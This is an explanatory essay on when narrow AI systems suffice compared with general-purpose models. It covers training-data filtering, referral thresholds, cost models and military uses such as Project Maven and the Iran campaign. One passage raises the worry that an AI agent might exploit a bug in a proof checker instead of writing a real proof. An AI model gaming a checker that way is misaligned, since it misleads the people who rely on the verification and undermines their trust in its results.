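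Moonshot ran the reverse experiment by taking specialised material away. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training to make misuse harder. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
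|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cyberattack material | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still improved on K3 by 47.7 percentage points, compared with 57.2 for the full version. Maier notes that Moonshot had given K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task at once. Exploiting a flaw requires understanding how programs work, and a model can learn most of that from ordinary programming. The filter may also have missed some relevant material.

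This result suggests that leaving one subject out of a general-purpose model's training is not enough to make it safe. K3.1 Pro could still solve four-fifths of the hacking tasks. Unlike a vehicle detector, it had learned a great deal about software.

### Does the kind of input explain the pattern?

One possible explanation is that general-purpose models do better when a task involves language or code and needs reasoning, while specialised models do better when the input is sensor readings or other numbers and the output has a fixed form. This fits the results in weather and mathematics well. It also fits GPT-4's results in finance, where it reasoned well about reports but labelled names poorly.

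Other results fit this pattern less well. Chess positions are easy to write as text, and people reason about them, but specialised chess programs play far better than general systems. Finding software flaws involves both code and reasoning, yet the security-trained Gemini beat the ordinary one. Numerical data also provides counterexamples. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, learned from many kinds of weather and climate data before its developers adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone paths. In each area, it outperformed established forecasting systems on most measures. Aurora only makes environmental forecasts, but its success, like TabPFN's, suggests that broad training can help with numerical data as well.

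A general-purpose model seems to do well when its training already covers most of what the task requires. Public text contains a lot of mathematics, medicine and computer code, but hardly any raw atmospheric data or labelled drone video. Google could still improve Gemini at security because it had useful data that the ordinary model had not been trained on, including more than ten years of results from its automated software testing. If a buyer has no such data, a specialised model will probably add little.

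The comparison also depends on whether a computer can check the answers. Developers can let a model attempt millions of mathematical or programming problems and reward the correct solutions. Williams raises the possibility that the resulting ability doesn't extend far beyond such fields, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A specialised program can also directly use a fast exact method where one exists, as in chess.

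On this account, a specialist's lead can disappear when developers of general-purpose models start training on similar data. Leads in mathematics and medical exams disappeared within a year or two. A lead that depends on secret sensor recordings should last longer, because those developers can't get the recordings.

### General-purpose models that call specialists

Buyers can combine the two kinds of system, using a general-purpose model to deal with the user and call a specialised system for the part of the work it does better.

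Suppose a port manager asks whether a crane can unload a ship on Thursday. The general-purpose model requests a wind forecast from a weather system, giving the place and hours in a fixed format. The weather system returns a list of wind speeds. The general-purpose model looks up the crane's safety limit, compares the two and writes a reply. The weather system does all the forecasting and does not need to interpret the manager's question.

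The weakness is that mistakes can enter at every stage. If the general-purpose model makes the right request 98% of the time, the forecast is good enough 95% of the time, and the model interprets it correctly 98% of the time, then:

chance of a sound answer = 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 91%

This assumes that the mistakes are independent and never cancel out. The model might request the forecast for the wrong day, mix up knots and metres per second, or give a wind speed without calling the forecaster. Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors by always requesting the forecast and rejecting replies in the wrong units.

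Google's CodeMender, a software agent that finds and repairs flaws, uses this design. For one of the tests that Popa and Flynn describe, it could call the security-trained Gemini up to five times before producing a single report. If each call has a chance p of finding a flaw and the calls are independent, then:

chance that at least one of five calls finds it = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

If each call to a model has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, five independent calls have about an 83% chance of finding it at least once, so a small specialist that is cheap to call repeatedly can compete with a much larger model. In practice the calls aren't independent, because weaker models tend to keep finding the same flaw.

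The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also depended on both general and narrow systems. It was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read in a day, so the mathematicians relied on proof checkers, narrow programs that only check whether each step follows from the rules. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used the general-purpose agent Claude Code to run the checks, and one checker went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

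A reliable checker makes an unreliable model far more useful. If a model finds a correct proof in 1% of its attempts, 300 independent attempts give it about a 95% chance of at least one success, and the checker rejects the failures. But when a commander asks for an assessment of the enemy's intentions, no program can verify the answer.

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one people care about. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, explains that mathematicians therefore put the accepted statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

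Checkers can also contain bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Joachim Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Breitner responded to the worry by writing a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof of its correctness. It was one of the programs that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

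## The conditions under which a narrow system is enough

Nobody would want to replace a proof checker with a general-purpose model, because its input always comes in the same formal language and the rules settle exactly which steps are valid. Few commercial or military tasks are so convenient. Seven conditions help a buyer judge whether a narrow system is enough for a task:

| Condition | A task that meets it | A task that doesn't |
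|---|---|---|
| Inputs stay stable | Checking bottles on a production line | Marking vehicles in all seasons |
| People can specify success and check it | Extracting the amount due from an invoice | Judging an enemy's intentions |
| Novel cases are rare, or the system can detect them | Sorting letters by postcode | Answering whatever customers ask |
| Errors are affordable | Recommending a film | Firing a weapon |
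| The volume of work repays the cost of building | Scoring a billion card payments | Handling one customs dispute a year |
| No opponent adapts | Forecasting the wind | Filtering fraud |
| Speed or the lack of a network rules out a large model | Steering a drone whose radio link is jammed | Drafting a contract |

A task doesn't have to meet all seven conditions. New films come out every week, so a film recommender's inputs are never stable, but a bad recommendation does the viewer almost no harm. A fraud filter faces opponents who adapt, but banks can tolerate this because customers complain about false charges, which gives the banks new labelled examples for retraining.

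The condition about speed and networks removes the alternative to a narrow system without making the system any better. When jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, as in Ukraine, onboard software may be enough only because nothing else can steer the drone.

An opponent can also make rare cases common, so past frequencies are a poor guide wherever somebody profits from the system's mistakes. If one honest payment in 10,000 looks odd this year, the proportion will probably be similar next year. But a fraudster who discovers an odd payment that the filter accepts will keep sending it until the bank notices.

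### Writing the limits down

SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for defining levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" to describe where a narrow system should work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition: the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These can include the weather, the place, the time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

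Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another drives only inside a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

The choice of domain determines what developers have to test. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, contrasts a shuttle on a fixed urban route, which will meet pedestrians and cyclists, with a system for dry, divided motorways. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle drives safely within its domain and detects when the conditions no longer hold. The vehicle must then reach a safe state by handing control to a human driver or bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Developers who can't show this may have to restrict the domain further. Buyers of any narrow system can also restrict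 its use. An army whose vehicle detector fails in snow can use it only in summer, but then needs something else for winter.

Another standard, ISO 34503, sets out how to write these descriptions. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it mainly concerns level 3, at which a person must take over on request, and level 4, at which the car needs no such help inside its domain. A level 5 car would have an unlimited domain but would still be a narrow system, since it could only drive.

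An army could write a similar domain for the invented drone software:

| Condition | Limit | How the drone can tell that it is outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 300 to 600 metres | Altimeter |
| Light | Daylight | Clock and light sensor |
| Weather | No snow, fog or heavy rain | Partly, from the contrast and colour of the image |
| Vehicles | 40 types in a catalogue | No direct way, because an unknown type may look like a known one or like no vehicle at all |

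The limit on vehicle types probably matters most to the soldiers, but the drone has no instrument to check it. An operational design domain also covers only the conditions its writers thought of and could describe. Daylight is easy to measure, but nobody can write a useful clause that excludes everything strange. A car that meets a sofa in the middle of the motorway on a dry afternoon is still within all the usual limits.

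### Tasks that resist specification

An operational design domain describes the inputs. Someone also has to specify what the system should do with them, and for some tasks this is the bigger obstacle.

People can do many things without being able to state the rules they follow. El-Mhamdi and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this: "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced analyst may recognise a decoy tank but be unable to explain how. Machine learning gets around part of this problem, because developers don't need to define a tank if enough people can identify one. But developers still need agreement on which answers are right, because without it they can't label training examples or score tests.

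El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a complete specification may be out of reach, partly because of its length. They treat a formal specification as a program that checks whether any other program does the task correctly. For sorting a list, this takes a few lines, which check that the output contains the same items in order. They report a conjecture that many other tasks have no specification shorter than a million lines. The EU's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from formal.

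The other reason is that people disagree about which posts a social network should remove. They may also be unsure of their own preferences, so no list of correct answers would satisfy everyone.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues don't conclude that such tasks should go without rules. Societies never managed to specify the right punishment for every crime, so they specified who decides and how the law can change. The WeBuildAI project took this approach to software that allocates donated food, giving donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity a say. A company can do something similar on a small scale by naming someone to settle disputed cases. This makes the answers consistent enough to train and test on, though it doesn't make them right.

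A specification can also fit its setting too closely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues borrow the biological term "hypertelia", which describes organs that have grown beyond their usefulness, such as antlers too heavy for the deer. An invoice reader that relies on the exact position of each field might work almost perfectly, then fail when the largest supplier redesigns its form.

### What theory can promise when inputs change

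A buyer would like to know in advance how much worse a system will get when its inputs change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the damage. It applies to a model that chooses between two answers, such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle". Suppose the model learned from summer footage and now has to work in winter. With probability at least 1 − δ:

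winter error ≤ summer error + ½D + 4 × √((2d × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The summer error is the share of summer cases that the model gets wrong. Developers can estimate it with an ordinary test.

The divergence, D, measures the difference between the two seasons by comparing how often two models of this kind disagree in each. If two models disagree on 2% of summer frames and 30% of winter frames, the gap is 28 percentage points. ½D is the largest such gap for any pair of these models. Estimating D requires no labels, because disagreements can be counted without knowing which model is right.

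The square-root term is there because developers see only a sample, here m unlabelled frames from each season. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible this kind of model is, and more flexible models need larger samples.

Finally, λ is the lowest sum of summer and winter errors that any single model of this kind can achieve. If λ is large, no such model handles both seasons well, and developers can't expect to find a good winter model by training on summer footage alone.

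The formula rarely gives a usable number. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using simple models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A model might learn from book reviews, for example, and then judge clothing reviews. These models had a VC dimension of 1,601, and each type of product had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 9.7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing about the model's accuracy. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million unlabelled reviews per product type. Large neural networks are far more flexible and would need many more. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that they had much too little data for meaningful numbers.

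More data wouldn't solve the other problems. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the limit is loose because D takes the worst case over all pairs of models, whereas a buyer cares about one model. Calculating D exactly is intractable even for simple models, so Ben-David and colleagues used an estimate that is always too low, which cannot support a guarantee. Even this underestimate put the distance from clothing to books and DVDs well above ½, so the limit was higher than the error rate of a coin toss.

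*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ "nonestimable". Measuring it requires labelled winter footage, and a developer who had enough of that could train on it instead. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with a term that is easier to interpret, the difference between the correct answers in the two settings. For the model to keep working, the inputs must look alike and the correct answers must stay the same. Suppose fraudsters learn to copy honest payments exactly. The payments look the same as last year's, so D is close to zero, but many payments of a kind that used to be honest are now fraudulent, and unlabelled data cannot reveal that change.

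The theory is more useful for monitoring. A bank can mix last year's payments with this month's and train a simple model to tell them apart. The estimated divergence is then:

divergence = 2 × (1 − share of old payments misjudged − share of new payments misjudged)

If the model misjudges half of each group, which is no better than chance, the divergence is 0. If it misjudges only 10% of each, the divergence is 1.6, and somebody should find out what has changed. In the experiments with reviews, training on a more distant type of product led to more errors.

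The theory also suggests that, with values close to those for the reviews, about 3,130 labelled examples from the new setting are enough to make any amount of old data useless or even harmful. That figure is for a simple model and would be different for a vehicle detector. Still, unstable inputs are a much smaller risk for a buyer who can quickly label a few thousand new cases after each change.

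### When to refer a case

If nobody can guarantee how a system will do on changed inputs, it can at least pass on the cases it is likely to get wrong. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for doing so. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs E, and a referral to a person costs R. If p is the probability that the system's best answer is wrong, then:

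expected cost of answering = p × E
refer the case if p × E > R, or p > R/E

If an error costs $1,000 and referring a case to a person costs $20, the threshold for referral is a 2% chance of error. Errors cost $10 per case on average when the chance is 1% and $50 when it is 5%, so the system should decide the first kind of case and refer the second.

For a fraud filter, this means accepting payments with less than a 2% probability of fraud, blocking those above 98%, and referring everything in between. This assumes that blocking an honest payment costs as much as accepting a fraudulent one. The filter doesn't need exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the upper threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

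The filter has to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer.

The estimates are least trustworthy for novel cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novel cases from ambiguous ones. A case is ambiguous if similar cases in the training data had different answers, for example a grey blur that was sometimes a van and sometimes a shed. More training data may not help, because the image may not show enough to tell which it is. Chow's rule handles ambiguous cases well, since a good model will give both answers a substantial probability.

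A case is novel if the training data contained nothing like it. It may result from a broken sensor, a gradual change in the world, a deliberate deception or a gap in the data. Most ordinary classifiers learn how the answer depends on the input, but not how common that kind of input is, so they cannot recognise a novel case.

Suppose a filter learned from payments of up to $900 and estimates the probability of fraud from the amount alone:

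probability of fraud = 1 / (1 + e^(−(amount − 500)/100))

For a payment of $500, the formula gives 50%, so the filter refers it. For a payment of $5,000, the formula gives almost 100%, so the filter blocks it, even though the filter has never been given a payment of $1,000 or more.

The usual remedy is a separate component that measures how far a case lies from the training data and refers it if the distance is too great. Developers can add one to an existing system without changing the model. But because it doesn't take the model's mistakes into account, it will refer some unusual but harmless cases and let through some familiar-looking cases that the model gets wrong. It is also hard to test. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the test data should represent the kinds of case the system ought to refer, but developers can't easily collect such data if nobody foresaw those cases.

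### A worked example

The following example is invented. An insurer has to decide a large number of claims. A wrong decision costs $1,000, and referring a claim to a person costs $20. The insurer can choose between two systems:

| | Narrow system | General-purpose system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar claims | 0.5% | 1% |
| Errors on novel claims | 60% | 10% |
| Running cost per claim | $0.01 | $0.50 |

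Let n be the share of claims that are novel. The average cost per claim is the running cost plus the expected cost of errors:

narrow = 0.01 + 1,000 × (0.005 × (1 − n) + 0.6n) = 5.01 + 595n
general = 0.50 + 1,000 × (0.01 × (1 − n) + 0.1n) = 10.50 + 90n

The narrow system is cheaper if:

5.01 + 595n < 10.50 + 90n
505n < 5.49
n < 1.09%

Although the narrow system makes half as many mistakes on familiar claims, it loses its advantage once about one claim in 92 is novel.

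Now suppose the narrow system detects 80% of the novel claims and refers them to a person, who always decides correctly. It still gets 60% of the remaining novel claims wrong:

average cost of a novel claim = 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 136
narrow with referral = 0.01 + 5 × (1 − n) + 136n = 5.01 + 131n

The narrow system is then cheaper if:

5.01 + 131n < 10.50 + 90n
41n < 5.49
n < 13.4%

Detecting unfamiliar claims helps far more here than improving accuracy on familiar ones. If the insurer halved the narrow system's error rate on familiar claims to 0.25% but added no detection, the limit would rise only from 1.1% to 1.6%.

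The figure of 13.4% ignores false referrals, meaning familiar claims that the narrow system sends to a person unnecessarily. It is also generous in another way, because the general-purpose system never refers anything. By Chow's rule it should refer novel claims too, since its 10% error rate on them is well above the 2% threshold. The limit changes a good deal with these assumptions:

| Assumptions | The narrow system is cheaper while novel claims are below |
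|---|---|
| Neither system refers claims | 1.1% |
| The narrow system refers 80% of novel claims | 13.4% |
| The narrow system also refers 10% of familiar claims by mistake | 10.1% |
| Both systems refer 80% of novel claims, with no false referrals | 5.2% |
| Neither system refers claims, and an error costs only $10 | 10.7% |

The limit in the last row is higher because errors there do little harm, so the narrow system's failures on novel claims matter less relative to its lower running cost.

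The insurer must also recover the cost of building the narrow system. Suppose that cost is $1 million, and the system refers 80% of novel claims and makes no false referrals. If 2% of claims are novel, the system saves $4.67 per claim and pays for itself after about 214,000 claims. If 13% are novel, it saves only $0.16 per claim and needs more than six million claims to pay for itself. A system just inside the limit may therefore never repay its cost.

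The insurer would have to estimate n, for example by having experts check a random sample of old claims and count the ones that fall outside the system's operating conditions. But that estimate will soon be out of date if dishonest claimants learn which unusual claims the system accepts.

### The falling price of general-purpose models

Running costs can determine the choice between a narrow and a general-purpose system when errors are cheap, but they matter little when an error costs $1,000. General-purpose models have become much cheaper to run.

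Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember, released on 9 November, as a model for work that agents repeat all day, such as extracting data, parsing long documents and routing requests. Companies might otherwise use narrow systems for much of this work. For requests of up to 200,000 tokens, Meta charges $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million of output, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). If a claim takes 2,000 tokens to read and the model writes 1,600 tokens, including its reasoning, then:

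cost per claim = 2,000 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 1,600 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.001

Suppose the general-purpose system's cost fell from $0.50 per claim to $0.001, a tenth of the narrow system's running cost in the example, and it made no more mistakes than before. With no referral, the limit would fall only from 1.1% to 1.0% if errors cost $1,000 each, but from 10.7% to 0.8% if they cost $10. Falling prices therefore weaken the case for narrow systems mainly in high-volume work where mistakes don't matter much, which is where that case used to be among the strongest.

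The assumption about mistakes is a large one, because cheap models are usually weaker. *Meta*, a comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, scores Ember at 36 on an index of general ability and Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, at 44. But Ember costs $0.14 per test task, while Muse Wonder costs $6.95. Muse Spark 1.3, released about two months before Ember, scores one point higher than Ember but costs $2.39 per task, 17 times as much.

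Competition can bring prices down quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that performance close to the best available had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. These prices are for a given test score, and two models with the same score may perform very differently on insurance claims.

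### Trying a small model first

A company can also send every case to a small model and pass only the difficult ones to a large model. If the small model costs s per case, the large one costs g, and the small model passes on a share r of the cases, then:

average running cost = s + r × g

Running a small model first and passing some cases on to a large model is cheaper than using the large model for everything if r < 1 − s/g, where r is the share of cases passed on, and s and g are the costs of running the small and large models on one case. If s is $0.01 and g is $0.50, this saves money even when the small model passes on 97% of its cases.

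The running cost excludes the cases that the small model gets wrong without passing them on, so this arrangement, like referral to a person, depends on detecting the cases that the small model can't handle. The cost of an error also determines where a difficult case should go. In the insurance example, sending a novel claim to the general-purpose model costs $0.50 plus a 10% chance of a $1,000 error, or $100.50 on average, compared with $20 for a person. If an error costs only $10, the model's average cost falls to $1.50, which makes it cheaper than a person. At that error cost, a narrow system that passes 80% of novel claims to the general-purpose model is cheaper than the general-purpose model alone as long as fewer than about 37% of claims are novel.

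The small model could be general rather than narrow. A company could use Ember only for claims, let it decide the easy ones, and have it pass the rest to Wonder.

### Speed and on-device AI

A general-purpose model can be cheap enough and still too slow. Artificial Analysis measured an average wait of 4.7 seconds before Ember began its answer at the faster of two settings, and 27 seconds for Wonder at its highest setting. The low-speed vehicle limited to 25 miles per hour would travel about 52 metres in 4.7 seconds and 300 metres in 27 seconds. Much of the wait is for reasoning, so a model that answers without reasoning would be quicker. But a camera that records 25 frames a second leaves only 40 milliseconds for each frame, and sending the video to a data centre and waiting for a reply can take that long by itself.

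On-device AI runs on the drone, vehicle or machine itself, so it keeps working when the network connection fails, and the data need not leave the device. The limits are memory, power, heat and weight. A vehicle detector with 10 million parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10 megabytes. A general-purpose model with 27 billion parameters needs about 13.5 gigabytes even at half a byte each, which is more memory than many small devices have.

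Models of that size have become surprisingly capable. In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that a 27-billion-parameter model had come within one point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, about 63 times as many. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the same model on a laptop with an Nvidia chip, where it completed a set of agent tasks in 18.7 minutes.

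Some places without a network can therefore now use a general-purpose model. An army truck or a ship can easily carry a computer as powerful as that laptop, and could use it to translate documents or diagnose a fault while cut off from headquarters. A cheap drone that has to react to each frame of video still needs a much smaller model.

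## What armed forces use, and for which tasks

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, sort the AI systems that armed forces use into four groups: support for decisions, weapons that pick or attack targets on their own, support for operations (such as maintenance and refuelling), and military bureaucracy. They object to debating "military AI" in general, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. For example, facial recognition may produce more false matches for some ethnic groups, while software that processes intercepted Russian radio is more likely to misinterpret a local expression.

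Whether a narrow system is enough also depends on the task, so this section starts with weapons and ends with office work.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

The software that steers Ukrainian drones to their targets when jamming cuts the radio link is a very narrow form of AI. Companies such as TAF Drones sell it as a "last mile" module, and the pilot still has to find and mark the target.

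Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets, because they are camouflaged. The two figures probably concern different tasks. The software needs only some contrast and a steady picture to follow a vehicle that the pilot has marked, but it has to recognise a vehicle to find it under a net.

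Hit rates also mean little unless one knows how heavy the jamming was. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits 60% of targets, a drone without a link or guidance software always misses, and the software hits 70% after the link fails. If jamming cuts the link on a share j of flights, then:

hit rate without software = (1 − j) × 60%
hit rate with software = (1 − j) × 60% + j × 70%

If jamming cuts 80% of the links, the software raises the overall hit rate from 12% to 68%. If jamming cuts only 10%, the rate rises from 54% to 61%. In both cases, the software's hit rate after a link is cut is 70%. Fog or snow would lower that figure, so a buyer also needs results for each kind of weather.

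Some missiles, such as Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars, have chosen their own targets for decades. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock onto a target without its operator in an emergency, using a model that its maker trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues object that this would amount to less than ten hours of film. But running time is a poor measure of training data, because ten thousand pictures from different seasons, distances and angles could be more useful than a million consecutive frames of the same tank.

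Larger aircraft are becoming much more autonomous, but not much more general. Supervised by a person on board, the German company Helsing's Centaur software flew a Saab Gripen fighter in a test against another Gripen flown by a human pilot. Centaur learned by trial and error in simulated air combat, and air combat is all it can do. The Royal Australian Air Force teaches that general-purpose models do not meet battlefield requirements. That is true for a drone or fighter that must react in a fraction of a second, but not always for a headquarters.

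### Air defence

Navies have used the Phalanx gun since about 1980 to detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and fires an interceptor unless that is open ground. Israel has claimed a success rate of about 90% for the rockets the system engages. Both systems are narrow and rely heavily on physics and fixed rules. A general-purpose model would add little, because a rocket's path is predictable and the response must come within seconds.

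Swarms of cheap drones are harder to stop because they can change course and arrive together. Germany's GhostPlay project simulates battles with AI on both sides, where one side attacks in swarms and the other learns to respond at machine speed. This is still research, and success in a simulation is weak evidence of how real radars would perform in bad weather.

Identifying an aircraft can be harder than hitting it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down. Narrow systems are good enough to intercept an obvious missile, but doubtful cases still need people. There is no public record of how well general-purpose models handle such cases.

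### Image recognition in Project Maven

Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the Pentagon's 2017 effort to find objects in drone video, but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then took over as the main contractor. By December 2017 US forces were already using Maven's vision models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on.

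One early case was the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American sensors were pointed at the compound when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and his two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Maven had worked as intended in finding the vehicle, but it couldn't determine who was inside or why they were there.

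Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The figures are old and the system has since improved, but few others have been published.

Whether a 60% detection rate is adequate depends on the alternative. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. A detector that finds 60% of the vehicles is a big improvement when nobody would otherwise watch the footage, but it is much worse than the person it might replace in a decision to fire.

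Shabibi found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, and reported that harm increased after the AI was introduced. However, the number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, so nobody outside the military can tell how much of that increase, if any, the software caused.

### Target recommendation and the Iran campaign

Israel uses two specialised systems to recommend targets, a step beyond recognising objects. Lavender gives people a risk score based on their phone use, social connections and changes of address, while Gospel proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so its error rate is hard to establish.

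The American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Maven and combines many sources of data on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user selects one, another algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result without changing programs.

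In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 Iraq war. Airwars reports that the US hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that Central Command's technology chief said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The Iraqi government said the strikes had also hit civilian sites. In May 2024, a contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). CSIS estimates that Maven had roughly 80,000 users by spring 2026.

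Palantir and Anthropic brought Claude to classified networks in late 2024, which gave Maven a general-purpose model. CSIS's account makes it possible to separate most of the work:

| Task in Maven | What does it |
|---|---|
| Finding vehicles and buildings in images | Narrow vision models |
| Matching aircraft and weapons to a target | Narrow ranking algorithm |
| Searching documents and answering questions in ordinary language | General-purpose model |
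| Finding patterns over time in thousands of detections | General-purpose model |
| Suggesting possible courses of action | General-purpose model, with human analysts |
| Ordering the strike | Human commander |

The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. The White House's list included more than 2,000 command posts, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial sites, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

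Accounts differ on how much Claude helped choose these targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that it mostly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting process. The *Washington Post*, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that the combined system suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. According to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, the Pentagon's AI chief said that Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's AI company, had played a direct part in the strikes. He was arguing at the time that keeping Grok running was vital to national security, so he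 had a reason to stress its importance.

An anonymous official told Manson that vision models had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models added a further factor of five. If the old limit was about 100 targets a day, it would rise to 1,000 with vision models and 5,000 with both. The campaign averaged about 340 a day, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that it settled at 300 to 500 after three weeks. The fivefold gain may be real, but it describes how fast the software could propose targets rather than how many the US struck.

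Maven was more than adequate for producing targets quickly, but that didn't win the war. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

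### The school in Minab

On the first day, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts reach at least 175.

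The known facts suggest that the error came from an outdated label, not from a vision model mistaking a school for a barracks. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, painted it bright colours and added playgrounds, according to Just Security. The US Defense Intelligence Agency never changed its label. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then included the site among its recommendations, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. No civilian-harm specialists assessed the site before the strike.

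The Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Officials have called the strike a human error, as have sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. That is a fair description of the outdated label, but faster targeting makes such a label more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, 50 reviewers each work ten hours a day, and one database entry in 500 is out of date. At 100 targets a day, each target gets five hours of reviewer time, and an outdated entry comes up about every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, each gets half an hour, and about two outdated entries come up every day.

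This is also a case where a narrow system was not enough. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A vehicle detector can't do work as varied as comparing a database entry with websites, maps and ten years of images, but a general-purpose model might. Yet Claude was already part of Maven that day, so having a general-purpose model did not help by itself. Someone had to give it the job of looking for contradictions, and then act on what it found.

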